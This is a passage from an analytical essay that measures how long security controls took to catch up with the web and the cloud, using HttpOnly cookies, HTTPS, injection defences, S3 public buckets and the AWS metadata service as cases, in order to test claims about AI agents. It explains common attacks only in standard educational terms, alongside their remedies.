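# How long security tooling took to catch up with the web, cloud, mobile and containers, and what that implies for AI agents

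## What counts as security catching up, and how is the delay measured?

A platform shift happens when much computing work moves to a new kind of system. In the shift to the web, documents and later whole applications moved into the browser. Later shifts were to smartphones, to the public cloud, where companies rent computers from firms such as Amazon instead of running their own, and to containers, which bundle a program with everything it needs so that it runs the same way on any machine. The next may be to AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by calling tools and acting on other systems, for instance by reading a mailbox and sending replies.

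New platforms bring new weaknesses, and remedies usually arrive after people have started using the platform. A control is a technical measure that prevents, limits or detects a security failure, such as a rule that locks an account after ten wrong passwords or a log of who opened which file. Security tooling means the products, built-in features and standards people use to apply controls. The lag model is the claim that the delays on past platforms predict the delay on a new one. Security companies now apply this model to AI agents, often with the cloud as the main precedent.

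The claim is hard to test because "catching up" can mean several things. A control may exist for years while hardly anyone has it switched on, and even once it is on almost everywhere, it may stop only one kind of attack. Measuring the delay requires choosing a starting event and a finishing event, and that choice affects the result more than almost anything else.

### Seven milestones and the lag

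Seven dates describe how a platform and its security develop.

| Milestone | What it dates |
|---|---|
| Launch | The platform becomes available to the public |
| Mainstream adoption | About half of a named population uses it |
| First serious harm | Someone first suffers serious damage through a weakness particular to the platform |
| First dedicated control | The first measure built for such a weakness ships |
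| Published baseline | The first widely accepted document on how to secure the platform appears |
| Secure default | A control is on unless the user turns it off |
| Majority coverage | More than half of the systems in use have the control in force |

Launch and mainstream adoption are adoption milestones. First serious harm marks the point where the need for a control became hard to ignore. The remaining four are control milestones, and the lag is a plain subtraction:

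lag = date of a control milestone − date of an adoption milestone

Two adoption milestones and four control milestones give eight possible lags for a single control on a single platform, and which one is useful depends on who is asking. A careful company that wants to know when it could have protected itself needs the date of the first dedicated control. The secure default and majority coverage matter much more for the ordinary user, who never changes a setting. A lag can be negative if a control ships before half the population has adopted the technology. The lag also depends on which population is counted, because half of all adults and half of all large companies may adopt the same technology years apart.

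### A worked example: HTTP-only cookies

A cookie is a small piece of text that a website stores in a visitor's browser. The browser sends it back with every later request, so the site can recognise someone who has already logged in. Anyone with a copy of a login cookie may be able to pose as its owner without the password.

Cross-site scripting is the usual way to get that copy. The attacker finds a page that displays text from outsiders, such as comments or search terms, without cleaning it. The attacker then plants a script, or small program, in that text. The victim's browser runs the script as though it belonged to the site. The script reads the cookie and sends it to a computer the attacker controls.

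An HTTP-only cookie breaks this chain at the reading step. The site adds the word "HttpOnly" when it sets the cookie. Howard (2002), a security manager at Microsoft, explained in *A technique to mitigate cookie-stealing XSS attacks* that the browser still sends the cookie to the site, but a script that tries to read it gets an empty string. He pointed out that the flag doesn't repair the underlying flaw, and wrote in Microsoft's *No Cookies for You!* (2002), "This isn't a cure, it's an insurance policy". He also noted that each site has to add the flag itself.

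Most of the milestones for this control are easy to date. CERN's *A short history of the Web* dates the public announcement of the web software to August 1991. Pew Research Center found that 52% of US adults used the internet in 2000, the first year of its series, so use may have reached half slightly earlier. Cross-site scripting got its name in January 2000 from a small group of Microsoft engineers, according to Microsoft's *Happy 10th birthday Cross-Site Scripting!* (2009). Naming the flaw doesn't show that it had caused harm, but by October 2002 Microsoft was describing the theft of cookies by script as one of the more common ways into computer systems. The year 2000 therefore seems a tolerable stand-in for the date of first serious harm, though perhaps a year or two early.

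The control shipped in 2002, in the first service pack for Internet Explorer 6. Stock, Johns and colleagues give 2001 in *How the Web Tangled Itself*, but that can't be right if, as Howard wrote, the browser team only devised the method in February and March 2002. Their study is more useful for later dates. They examined archived copies of the 500 leading sites of each year from 1997 to 2016, and found that these sites began using the control in 2006 and just over 40% used it by 2016.

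Zhou and Evans give the dates in between in *Why Aren't HTTP-only Cookies More Widely Deployed?*. Ruby on Rails, a popular toolkit for building websites, turned the HTTP-only flag on by default in March 2009. The official cookie standard is probably the nearest thing to a published baseline for a single control, and in March 2010 the flag was still only in a draft of that standard.

Subtracting calendar years gives this:

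| From | To | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream adoption, 2000 | First dedicated control, 2002 | 2 |
| Mainstream adoption, 2000 | Secure default in one toolkit, 2009 | 9 |
| Mainstream adoption, 2000 | Published baseline, still a draft in 2010 | 10 or more |
| Launch, 1991 | First dedicated control, 2002 | 11 |
| Mainstream adoption, 2000 | Majority coverage of leading sites, not seen by 2016 | 16 or more |
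| Launch, 1991 | Majority coverage of leading sites, not seen by 2016 | 25 or more |

The same one-word flag took 2 years or more than 25, depending on how the delay is measured. Small dating errors also matter when the lag is short. The mistaken date of 2001 would halve the shortest lag, from 2 years to 1.

The long lags are also hard to measure because nobody can observe majority coverage directly. The archive's crawler never logs in, and many sites set the important cookie only after login, so Stock and colleagues call their figure a lower bound. In 2010, Zhou and Evans registered by hand at 50 major sites and logged in. Eight sites used the flag before login and another 16 only afterwards. A crawler would have found the flag on 16% of the sites, when 48% used it, just short of a majority.

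The choice of denominator can also change the answer. W3Techs' *Usage of HttpOnly Cookies as site element broken down by ranking* (2026), a running survey of web technology, found that 24.2% of all websites and 41.5% of the top 1,000 used HTTP-only cookies in April 2026. By that measure, majority coverage still hasn't arrived 26 years after mainstream adoption. But many sites set no cookie for a casual visitor, so they have nothing to flag. W3Techs' *Usage of Non-HttpOnly Cookies as site element broken down by ranking* (2026) found unflagged cookies on 39.4% of the top 1,000 two months earlier. Some sites set both kinds, so at most 41.5 + 39.4 = 80.9% set any cookie. Among top sites that set a cookie, then, at least 41.5 / 80.9, or 51%, use the flag on one or more of them, which is a majority.

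The result changes again when we count cookies instead of sites. HTTP Archive's *Cookies* found, in a July 2025 crawl of the million most popular sites, that the flag was on 12% of the cookies that sites set themselves and about 26% of those set by outside parties such as advertisers. Most cookies have nothing to do with logging in, and the login cookies are the ones that need protecting, so these low percentages are less worrying than they seem.

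Adding the flag seems to have been safe for most sites. Zhou and Evans wrote a browser extension that forced the flag onto the 26 sites without it, and only one broke, a Chinese social network whose chat feature read the login cookie. But the makers of Django, another toolkit, had held back partly because the flag would cause errors on servers with older versions of Python. The flag also gave no protection until both the browser and the site had changed.

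Coverage is far higher where somebody else made the decision for the site owner. In December 2025, the HttpOnly flag was in use on 86.6% of sites built with Ruby and 20.4% of those built with PHP, according to W3Techs' *Usage of HttpOnly Cookies as site element* (2025). The gap between ready-made site builders is wider still. W3Techs' *Usage of HttpOnly Cookies as site element* (2026) lists 91.5% for Shopify, 12.4% for WordPress and 1.0% for Wix. The two comparisons overlap because Shopify runs on Ruby on Rails. They also don't prove that defaults are the cause, since an online shop needs cookies more than a blog does. Still, differences this large are hard to explain by site owners each weighing up the risk.

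The lag to majority coverage measures how long one defence took to spread, but the attack it defends against may continue by other routes, as cross-site scripting has. The Microsoft engineer who told the naming story in 2009 hoped to be celebrating the death of cross-site scripting ten years later. Microsoft's *Why XSS still matters* (2025) reports that the company had dealt with more than 970 cases since January 2024, and that the flaw made up 15% of the company's important or critical cases in the year to July 2025.

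### The exposure gap

A lag says nothing about how many people were unprotected while it lasted. The exposure gap does. Let *a(t)* be the share of a population that uses a platform at time *t*, and *c(t)* the share that uses it with the control in force. The exposure gap from launch to time *T* is the area between the two curves:

E = ∫₀ᵀ [a(t) − c(t)] dt

With a population of companies, the unit is the company-year: one company working unprotected for one year.

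Suppose two platforms launch on the same day and differ only in how fast a group of 100 companies adopts them. Neither has a security control for the first five years. At the start of year six, an update to each platform turns on a control for everybody. The lag from launch to majority coverage is five years for both.

| Unprotected companies | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Exposure gap |
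|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow platform | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 150 company-years |
| Fast platform | 40 | 80 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 420 company-years |

The fast platform accumulates 2.8 times as much exposure as the slow one. Measuring the lag from mainstream adoption reflects part of this difference. The slow platform reaches half of the companies in year 5 and the fast one in year 2, so the lag to year 6 is one year for the slow platform and four years for the fast one.

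A lag to majority coverage doesn't account for partial protection. Suppose half the companies on the fast platform install a control by hand at the start of year 3. The exposure gap falls from 420 to 270 company-years, but the date of majority coverage doesn't change, because a majority requires more than half.

The exposure gap resembles an older measure, the "window of exposure" that Schneier (2000) described in *Crypto-Gram*. That window applies to a single software flaw and stays open until the maker issues a fix and users install it. The danger from the flaw rises as more people learn to exploit it, and Schneier argued that the aim should be to shrink the area under the curve of that danger over time. The exposure gap instead counts the systems without a control across a whole platform. One of Schneier's examples fits both measures. In early 2000, thieves stole credit card data through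 a flaw in Microsoft's web server software for which a fix had been available for a year and a half.

One weakness of the exposure gap is that it treats every system alike. A bank and a hobby site each add one system-year per year, whether or not any attacker targets them. The gap measures opportunity for harm, so estimating actual harm requires separate evidence.

### What the published estimates count

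Most of the round numbers in circulation use none of the control milestones. They end when somebody founded a company.

Rebholz writes in *Agentic Decompression Sickness* that every previous computing revolution gave security teams 20 to 30 years to catch up. Evoke Security, which sells tools for securing AI agents, published the article on its site. Rebholz counts 30 years for the personal computer, from the mid-1980s to 2013, when an analyst at the research firm Gartner coined the term "endpoint detection and response" for software that watches individual machines for signs of attack. CrowdStrike, a leading seller of such software, had started two years earlier. Rebholz also notes that firewalls and anti-virus programs became popular as demand for PCs grew, so the delay would be much shorter if measured to the first dedicated security control.

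The article gives a delay of about 20 years for the cloud, from Amazon's cloud launch in the mid-2000s to 2020, when Wiz, now the best-known cloud security company, started. Those dates are closer to 15 years apart. Some investors in security start-ups count from Amazon's first cloud services in 2006 to Wiz's start in 2020 and get 14 years.

*Every Technology Wave Creates a Security Wave* (2026), by the chief executive of the compliance software company Drata, also ends at Wiz but starts in May 2011, when Amazon released its tool for controlling who may do what in a cloud account, and so arrives at "roughly a decade". But that tool is itself a security control. The interval between a control and a company includes no adoption milestone, so it isn't a lag. Counting from the launch of Amazon's cloud to the release of its access tool gives a lag of 5 years.

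These accounts all come from people who sell or invest in security products, and an end point that makes existing tools look late suggests a need for new ones. That doesn't make their dates wrong, but a founding date records when a few people judged that a market existed, and a company protects nobody on the day it is founded. Drata is fairly open about this. It calls Amazon's built-in features good products and argues only that they failed to capture the business. Customers who used Amazon's access tool in 2015 had some protection, regardless of who later earned the revenue.

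Rebholz's contrast with AI agents has a different fault. Rebholz writes that earlier revolutions allowed 20 to 30 years and that agents "gave us two". Those two years run from the 2023 launch of Cursor, an AI code editor, to the 2025 release of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They measure time to adoption, and the article lists security maturity for agents as still pending. By the article's own dates, the comparable figure for the cloud is about ten years, from Amazon's launch to mainstream use in the mid-2010s. The gap between ten years and two is still large, but it is a gap in how fast people adopted the technology.

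## How long did the web take?

The HttpOnly flag limits the damage from one kind of flaw, but the web also had two much larger problems. The first was that traffic between browsers and sites was unencrypted, so anyone along the route could read or change it. Web encryption was available before most people were online and now covers nearly all browsing in rich countries. The second problem was injection. Many sites mixed text from strangers into their own code, which let attackers make a site carry out instructions its owner never wrote. Remedies for injection appeared at about the same time as web encryption, yet injection still tops one of the main lists of reported flaws.

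### Encryption: from SSL to half of page loads

HTTP, the web's basic protocol, sends pages and passwords unencrypted. HTTPS sends the same messages encrypted. When a browser connects, the site presents a certificate, a file in which a certificate authority (an organisation the browser trusts) vouches that an encryption key belongs to that site. The browser and the site then agree on a secret key and use it to encrypt everything that follows. An eavesdropper can usually still see which site someone is visiting and roughly how much data moves, but can't read the contents or alter them unnoticed.

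Netscape, which made the leading browser of the time, published the encryption protocol SSL 2.0 in February 1995. In May 2000 the Internet Engineering Task Force, which issues the internet's technical standards, published instructions for running the web over TLS, the successor to SSL. About half of US adults were online that year, but for more than a decade afterwards most sites encrypted little beyond logins and payments.

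In January 2011, Facebook found that somebody with control over Tunisia's networks was inserting code into its unencrypted login page to collect passwords across the country. Serious harm probably began earlier, but passive eavesdropping leaves few traces, so 2011 is best treated as the latest possible date for its start.

In 2014 Firefox loaded under 30% of pages over HTTPS, according to the browser's usage data in *The State of https Adoption on the Web* (Kerschbaumer, Braun et al., Mozilla, 2025). The share then climbed fast, and by November 2016 more than half of the pages that Chrome users loaded on desktop came over HTTPS (Google, *Here's to more HTTPS on the web!*, 2016). *Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web* (Felt, Barnes et al.) confirmed a majority for desktop users of both browsers in February 2017, though Chrome users on Android were still below half.

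The date of HTTPS adoption depends on what the browser counts. Felt and colleagues give the example of two people who search Google over HTTPS and then open the same nine results, all on plain HTTP sites. One opens each result in a new tab, so one of the ten page loads is encrypted. The other uses the back button between results, which loads Google again each time, so nine of the 18 page loads, or 50%, are encrypted.

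Counting sites instead of page loads moves the date by up to three years, because a few big sites receive most of the visits. In February 2017, Felt and colleagues found that 10% of a list of about a million sites sent visitors to HTTPS by default. (They give 17% in their discussion section, which doesn't match their own measurements.) Security researcher Scott Helme, who has been crawling a similar list for a decade, counted 528,498 sites redirecting to HTTPS in March 2020 (Helme, 2026). That is a majority even if all million sites responded. So sites passed the halfway mark between early 2017 and early 2020.

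Geography matters at least as much. In February 2017, HTTPS accounted for 63% of page loads in Chrome on Windows in the United States, 36% in Japan and 29% in South Korea. Japan and South Korea have since caught up, with over 90% in Firefox in January 2025, but that month Kerschbaumer and colleagues measured only 55% in Myanmar and 51% in Sudan. Sudan had thus only just reached a majority, which American desktop users had passed by early 2017.

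### What Let's Encrypt, browser warnings and the federal mandate changed

A site owner in 2015 had to buy a certificate, install it by hand and remember to renew it. The five largest certificate authorities charged an average of $178 a year for one domain and $766 for a certificate that also covered its subdomains, according to FOSSlife's *Open Source Success*. Let's Encrypt, a certificate authority run by the nonprofit Internet Security Research Group (ISRG), made certificates free and automated most of the work. Software on the site's server proves that it controls the domain, fetches a certificate and later renews it. Aas, Barnes and colleagues (2019) add in *Let's Encrypt* that automation reduces configuration errors, which can open security holes.

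ISRG (2025) dates the first certificate to September 2015, the millionth to March 2016 and the hundred-millionth to June 2017. It also credits the site builders Squarespace and Shopify with much of the growth that led to a million new certificates a day in 2018. When a site builder switches on HTTPS, all its customers get it, even if they know nothing about certificates.

It is harder to say how much of the rise was due to Let's Encrypt. ISRG says the encrypted share of page loads went from below 30% to around 80% in about five years, but ISRG's *A Note from our Executive Director* (Aas, 2025) gives a higher starting point of 39%. If the lower figure describes 2014 and the higher one late 2015, which would fit the Firefox data, roughly ten points of the growth came before Let's Encrypt could have had much effect.

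Comparing large and small sites helps a little in explaining why HTTPS spread. Among 100 leading sites outside Google, the share with HTTPS by default rose from 24% to 44% in the year to February 2017. A price of $178 can't have held back companies of that size. Felt and colleagues attribute that rise to public demand and to browser features that work only over HTTPS, such as those that let a site function offline. On their million-site list, the share that offered HTTPS at all rose from 30% to 40% in ten months, and they attribute growth among smaller sites to Let's Encrypt and site builders. That explanation seems plausible to me, but it rests on timing and site size, and several things changed at once.

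Browser warnings came too late to explain the first half of the web's move to HTTPS. Chrome and Firefox began warning about passwords and card numbers on HTTP pages in early 2017, when more than half of desktop page loads were already encrypted, and Chrome labelled every HTTP page "Not Secure" only from July 2018. Google had announced its plans in advance, so some site owners may have switched early, but the warnings more likely helped with the later growth. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) reports that the encrypted share in Chrome rose from 30–45% in 2015 to 95–99% around 2020, depending on the operating system.

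In June 2015 the White House budget office ordered US federal agencies to put all their public websites on HTTPS by the end of 2016. The order must have had little direct effect on worldwide HTTPS totals, since federal sites account for little of what people browse. But unlike free certificates and warning labels, it took the decision away from individual site managers.

Some owners had also feared that switching to HTTPS would lose them money. An encrypted page needs encrypted advertisements, and a change of address can disrupt search rankings. In 2016 Google published reassurances from the retailer Wayfair and the news site CNET, which had seen no meaningful loss of search traffic, and from the *Washington Post*, which had seen no material loss of revenue from Google's ad exchange. Google wanted more sites to switch and chose the examples, so they show only that it was possible to switch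 without significant losses.

### Why the secure default came last

In June 2026, 80% of the sites that responded to Helme's crawler (658,038 of 819,002) redirected visitors to HTTPS. But the visitor's first request still goes out over HTTP, and an attacker on the network can intercept it and keep the visitor on an unencrypted copy of the site. The HTTP Strict Transport Security (HSTS) header makes the browser use HTTPS for all later visits. Browsers also ship with a list of sites for which they use HTTPS from the first visit. Helme found the header on 31% of responding sites, and only about a fifth of those had the settings needed to join the list.

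Browser makers could close the gap by refusing to load an HTTP page without the user's consent. Chrome has offered this as an option since 2022, and Firefox has a similar mode, but few people look for such settings. According to Kerschbaumer and colleagues, only about two million Firefox users turned the mode on, and a third of them later turned it off.

Google made warnings before insecure HTTP connections the default in Chrome in the autumn of 2026. *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* (DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues, 2026) explains why the earlier "Not Secure" label hadn't been enough. Users overlook it, it never appears during a quick redirect, and by the time it does appear the data has already been sent. The paper argues that when HTTP was still common, a label was the strongest warning a browser could give without ruining the browsing experience. By 2025, however,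 the median user in a trial on a small share of Chrome users saw less than one warning a week.

The strict default arrived about ten years after HTTPS reached majority coverage, because Google could turn it on only once it would rarely interrupt people. The default still excludes private addresses, such as the settings page of a home router. Millions of routers share the address 192.168.0.1, so no certificate authority can verify who owns it.

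### Injection: when a site mistakes text for instructions

Most sites keep their data in a database and query it in a language called SQL. A badly written login page might build its query by pasting in whatever the visitor typed:

`SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = 'anna' AND password = 'rose'`

If an attacker types `anna' -- ` in the name field, the quotation mark ends the name early, and the two dashes make the database ignore the rest of the line, including the password check. The attacker is then logged in as Anna. This attack is called SQL injection, and variations of it can copy or delete whole tables. Cross-site scripting, the attack whose damage HTTP-only cookies limit, exploits the same mistake in a web page instead of a database query.

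Both flaws have reliable remedies. Programs can prevent SQL injection with prepared statements, which send the database a query with blanks in it and the values separately, so the database never treats a value as an instruction. Java's standard database interface had included prepared statements since 1997, though programmers valued them largely for speed. Sites can prevent cross-site scripting by "escaping" outside text, which means replacing characters such as `<` with codes that the browser displays but doesn't act on.

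In December 1998, the hacker magazine *Phrack* published what people usually regard as the first description of SQL injection, by Jeff Forristal, writing as "rain.forest.puppy". Public warnings about cross-site scripting followed in February 2000, weeks after Microsoft's engineers named it. In an early officially recorded case of harm, a visitor to the clothing company Guess's online shop used SQL injection to read customers' card numbers in February 2002. The US Federal Trade Commission took action against the company the following year.

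The first products aimed at these attacks were web application firewalls, which stand in front of a site and block requests that look malicious. Perfecto Technologies released one called AppShield in 1999, and a free alternative, ModSecurity, followed in 2002. A firewall can protect a site when nobody has time to fix a flaw in its code, but the flaw remains, and an attacker may find a way to word the request that the firewall doesn't recognise.

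Guidance came next, when the Open Web Application Security Project (OWASP), a volunteer organisation, started its Top Ten list of risks in 2003. OWASP (2025) describes the list as an awareness document that has grown into a "pseudo standard" for compliance and training. A binding rule took longer. In 2006 the payment card industry's security standard, which applies to companies that handle card data, gained a clause requiring them to have their public web applications reviewed for flaws or put a firewall in front of them. The clause became compulsory on 30 June 2008, nine and a half years after Forristal's article. Since 31 March 2025 the standard has required an automated tool that detects and blocks attacks, so a review alone is no longer enough.

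Toolkits for building websites then took over much of the work of preventing both flaws. Ruby on Rails and Django, released in 2004 and 2005, included components that build database queries for the programmer and handle outside values safely in ordinary use. Automatic escaping of text in web pages became the default in Django 1.0 in 2008 and in Rails 3.0 in 2010. The security firm NVISO now sees the effect in its testing, and its *OWASP Top 10 2025* (2026) reports that developers using modern toolkits nearly have to go out of their way to create either flaw.

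Yet neither flaw has gone away. OWASP's *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025), the newest edition, ranks injection fifth, down from third in 2021. Injection still has more publicly catalogued vulnerabilities than any other category on the list. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025), which draws on such vulnerabilities, ranks cross-site scripting first and SQL injection second.

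The two rankings are compatible. OWASP groups many weaknesses into each category and relies heavily on the share of tested applications that contain them, while a count of reported flaws rises with the amount of software and the number of people looking for flaws. Toolkit defaults also don't protect old code or hand-written queries. OWASP's data lags too, because OWASP says years may pass before testers can reliably check for a new weakness at scale. A fall in the rankings may therefore reflect newer problems as much as progress on injection.

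### What archived and live sites reveal about coverage

Nobody outside a company can see whether its database queries are safe, but scripts that run in the visitor's browser are public, and the Internet Archive has kept old copies. Stock and colleagues used these copies to test each year's 500 leading sites, going back to 1997, for cross-site scripting flaws. Their study also supplied some of the cookie dates.

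The researchers loaded archived pages in a modified browser that traced text an attacker could control, such as part of a web address, to places where the browser might run it as code. Software then generated an attack for each suspicious path and tried it. Some attacks needed a page address the archive had never saved, so the researchers checked a sample of those by hand and confirmed flaws on 142 of 427 sites.

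A few sites were already vulnerable in 1997, eight years before a researcher described this browser-side form of the attack. The share of vulnerable sites rose from 2003 as sites moved more of their work into the browser, stayed at about 12–14% from 2007 to 2012, and was around 8% in 2016. These figures are lower bounds, and they exclude flaws in server code because that code is probably lost for good. The decline was modest, but sites were also becoming far more complicated, and by 2016 the average site loaded scripts from almost 12 outside domains.

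The same archive shows how much the effort of installing a control affects its spread. In clickjacking, an attacker places an invisible copy of a real site over a harmless-looking page, so that a click meant for something like a game presses a button on the real site. After a demonstration in 2008, browser makers added support for a header called X-Frame-Options, which stops other sites from embedding a page. A site owner can add it with one line and only where needed. Stock and colleagues found it on 20% of the leading sites within two years of all three major browsers supporting it, and on 53% by 2016.

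Content Security Policy (CSP) is a much stronger defence and much harder to install. The site tells the browser which sources it may run scripts from. By default, a policy that restricts scripts also blocks inline scripts, which are written directly into the page, because injected code usually ends up there. But many sites rely on their own inline scripts, which the owner has to rewrite or individually mark as trusted. All three major browsers supported CSP from 2012, but in 2016 fewer than 10% of the leading sites used it.

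In *Complex Security Policy?*, Roth, Barron and colleagues followed 10,000 popular sites through the archive from 2012 to 2018 to see what happened when owners tried CSP. CSP has a trial mode that reports violations without blocking anything. Of the 449 sites that used it to test script and content restrictions, 251 never went on to enforce any. Others spent months updating their lists of permitted sources before giving up. More than half of the 1,233 sites that enforced a policy used it for other purposes, such as forcing HTTPS.

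By June 2026 CSP had spread to 170,057 of the sites in Helme's crawl, or 21%, up from 1,365 sites in 2015. Of these policies, 46.8% contain the setting "unsafe-inline", which permits the inline scripts that CSP should stop. That share includes some policies where the setting has no effect in newer browsers. Roth and colleagues explain that browsers ignore it if the policy also marks trusted scripts with a one-time code called a nonce, and some sites include both to support old browsers. The 46.8% also leaves out policies that only force HTTPS, which don't restrict scripts at all. Nonces are a more direct sign of serious use, and they appear in 41,936 policies, or on about 5% of responding sites.

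The easy controls are more widely used, though less widely than on the leading sites. In 2026, 40% of responding sites used X-Frame-Options, which defends against clickjacking, and 77,873 sites used a newer CSP setting that does the same job. Even if no site used both, the total would be 405,791, or 49.5%. Helme reads only home pages and may miss protection on login or payment pages, but on this evidence clickjacking defences still hadn't reached a majority of sites 17 years after the first browsers supported them. The HttpOnly flag is more common, appearing on 71% of the sites that set a cookie.

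Coverage can also be a misleading sign of how secure a site is. Stock and colleagues found no browser-side scripting flaws among the earliest adopters of X-Frame-Options and HSTS, while later adopters were about as vulnerable as sites with no such headers. The samples were small, but the likely explanation is that careful companies adopted the headers first and others followed. Early figures for a new control may therefore reflect which companies adopted it more than how well it works.

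### The web's milestones

The table uses 1991 for the web's launch and 2000 for mainstream adoption. Numbers in brackets are years from mainstream adoption, and a minus sign means the control came before it. For encryption, the table uses Chrome's strict setting as the secure default. Firefox's private windows have tried HTTPS first since 2021, but they fall back to HTTP without asking the user. For injection, the secure default is automatic escaping in Django and Rails, which protects only sites built with those frameworks. The harm dates are the least certain entries.

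| Problem | Launch | Mainstream adoption | First serious harm | First dedicated control | Published baseline | Secure default | Majority coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption | 1991 | 2000 | By 2011 | 1995 (−5) | 2000 (0) | 2026 (26) | 2016 by desktop page loads (16); 2017–2020 by sites (17–20) |
| Injection | 1991 | 2000 | 2000–2002 | 1999 (−1) | 2003 (3) | 2008–2010 (8–10) | Unknown for safe code; CSP at 21% of sites in 2026 (over 26) |

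## How long did the cloud take?

A cloud provider can change security across its whole platform, because it runs the machines and chooses every customer's default settings. No single company had that kind of control over the web's move to HTTPS, so one might expect security to have caught up faster in the cloud.

Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), launched the storage service S3 on 14 March 2006. S3 cost 15 cents per gigabyte per month (Amazon, *S3 Provides Application Programming Interface for Highly Scalable Reliable, Low-Latency Storage*, 2006). Later that year, AWS released a test version of EC2, which rents out virtual servers, at ten cents an hour (AWS, *Amazon EC2 Beta*).

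A cloud provider and its customer divide the security work, which AWS calls the shared responsibility model. The provider guards the buildings, maintains the hardware and keeps customers' virtual servers isolated from each other. The customer decides who may log in, which files outsiders can read and what software runs on the servers. A customer can therefore suffer a breach even when all the provider's systems work as designed.

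### Amazon's first controls

AWS had offered isolated private networks since 2009, according to AWS's *Happy 20th Birthday, Amazon EC2* (2026), but colleagues who used the same account still had to share its passwords and keys. In September 2010, AWS previewed Identity and Access Management (IAM), which gives each person separate credentials and permissions (AWS, 2010). IAM launched fully in May 2011, according to AWS's *Happy 10th Birthday* (2021). From August 2011, staff could also sign in with their existing company accounts and receive temporary credentials.

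The next major control was CloudTrail, a log of who did what in an account, which AWS launched in November 2013 (AWS, 2013). Customers had to switch it on until 2017, when AWS enabled it for everyone with seven days of history (*New – Amazon Web Services Extends CloudTrail to All AWS Customers*). In November 2017, AWS released GuardDuty, which searches logs for signs of attack.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, published general guidance in 2009. The Center for Internet Security (CIS), a nonprofit that writes security baselines, published the first detailed checklist for AWS accounts in February 2016. The 2016 date is the better one for a published baseline because an administrator could check an account against the CIS list item by item.

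Access management arrived 5 years after the 2006 launch, activity logs after 7, the checklist after 10 and threat detection after 11. Mainstream adoption is harder to date. Rebholz puts it in the mid-2010s, and 2015 is a workable estimate for companies, give or take two years. If it was 2015, access management came 4 years before mainstream adoption and activity logs 2 years before, so a typical company could have used both from its first day in the cloud.

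### How private storage became public

S3 keeps files in buckets. New buckets have always been private, but an owner can open one to the public, for instance to serve the images on a website. Owners could do this in several ways, including setting a policy for the whole bucket or separate permissions for single files. One option granted access to "authenticated users", which meant anyone with an AWS account, although it sounds like a company's own staff.

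Datadog, which sells cloud monitoring and security tools, suggests another cause in *State of AWS Security* (2022). After repeated "access denied" errors, a team may loosen the rules until the errors stop. Continella, Polino and colleagues (2018), in *There's a Hole in that Bucket!*, point to the difficulty of managing access rules as systems grow.

Warnings about public Amazon S3 buckets came early. CRN's *Amazon S3 Users Exposing Sensitive Data, Study Finds* reports that in about 2011 the independent researcher Robin Wood published a tool for finding open corporate buckets. In March 2013 Will Vandevanter, of the security company Rapid7, searched for businesses' buckets using a list of Fortune 1000 names. He found 12,328 buckets, of which 1,951 (16%) were public and exposed more than 126 billion files, according to Threatpost's *Sensitive Enterprise Data Exposed in Amazon S3 Public Buckets*.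 Buckets that a stranger can find by name may not be typical, and some of the files were probably meant to be public.

Some commentators blamed the customers, as in ITPro's *AWS S3 problems*, because the default was private and somebody had changed it. This did nothing to stop other customers from making the same mistake.

Amazon tried reminders first. In 2017, after a breach that affected millions of Dow Jones customers, it emailed the administrator of every account with a public bucket, according to AUSCERT (2018), an Australian cyber emergency response team. That November it added an orange warning label for public buckets. Meanwhile, new tools had made public buckets easier to find, and some offered public search listings.

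Fortune (2018) describes two of the exposures from this period. The consultancy Accenture left over 137 gigabytes of data open, including 40,000 unencrypted passwords. Spyfone, which sold phone surveillance software to parents, exposed several terabytes of photos from phones its customers monitored. Researchers found both exposures, so neither case proves that a criminal found the data first. TechTarget's *How to block public access for AWS S3 bucket security* concludes that none of Amazon's 2017 measures seemed to work.

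AWS (2018) then released a stronger control, Block Public Access, on 15 November. It overrides the other permissions, so an administrator can turn it on for a whole account and close every bucket to the public, including those colleagues create later, without finding each mistake.

The block was optional at first. By late 2022 it was the default for buckets created through the AWS website, but not for those created by software. AWS began applying it to all new buckets on 5 April 2023 and had finished in every region by 28 April (AWS, 2023). According to AWS's *Heads-Up*, users can still make a bucket public by removing the block and then granting access.

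The blocking setting arrived 12 years and 8 months after S3 launched, and it became the default 17 years and 1 month after launch. Measured from mainstream adoption in about 2015, the lags were about 3 years to the setting and 8 years to the default. Rapid7's count came more than five years before the blocking setting, so a lack of awareness doesn't fully explain the delay.

These figures depend on treating the block as the control. Privacy was the default from the first day, so counting that default as the control would make the lag from launch zero. But customers could turn the default off by accident without noticing, and the block made it harder to turn off.

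Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2024) reports the block on 79% of the S3 buckets in its sample, up from 73% a year earlier, so most of them had it by 2023 at the latest. *Key learnings from the 2025 State of Cloud Security study* (Tafani-Dereeper, 2025) says adoption is levelling off and notes that the 2023 default doesn't apply to older buckets.

The share of S3 buckets that were actually public hardly changed, from 1.5% in 2023 to 1.48% in 2024. Many of these may be public on purpose. In 2022, only 2% of buckets were public, but 36% of the organisations that used S3 had at least one. The improvement was clearer in Microsoft's cloud, where the public share of storage containers fell from 5% to 2.6% in the year after autumn 2023, around the time Microsoft began blocking public access by default on new storage accounts.

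### Capital One and the metadata service

The other well-documented weakness came from an earlier security improvement. A virtual server often needs access to other parts of a customer's cloud, for instance to read files from a bucket. Since June 2012, AWS has let customers assign permissions to the server itself, so programmers no longer have to write permanent keys into their code. Programs on the server instead get temporary credentials from the instance metadata service, an internal address that outsiders can't reach directly.

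But an attacker can sometimes reach that address through a web application. Many applications fetch addresses that visitors supply, for example to preview a link. In server-side request forgery, the attacker supplies the address of the metadata service. Because the application runs on the server, the service returns the credentials to it, and the application passes them back to the attacker.

In July 2019 the bank Capital One disclosed that an intruder had obtained personal data on about 100 million people in the United States. Datadog lists the breach among those that used this technique. It also quotes a letter in which Senator Ron Wyden asked Amazon whether such a flaw had contributed and noted that experts had been warning about it for years.

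AWS released a hardened version, IMDSv2, in November 2019. Sivaji and Levinson explain in *Get the full benefits of IMDSv2 and disable IMDSv1* that a program must first send a special type of request to create a secret token, then use that token to retrieve anything. An attacker who forges a request can usually choose its address but not its type or the extra information sent with it, so most such attacks fail.

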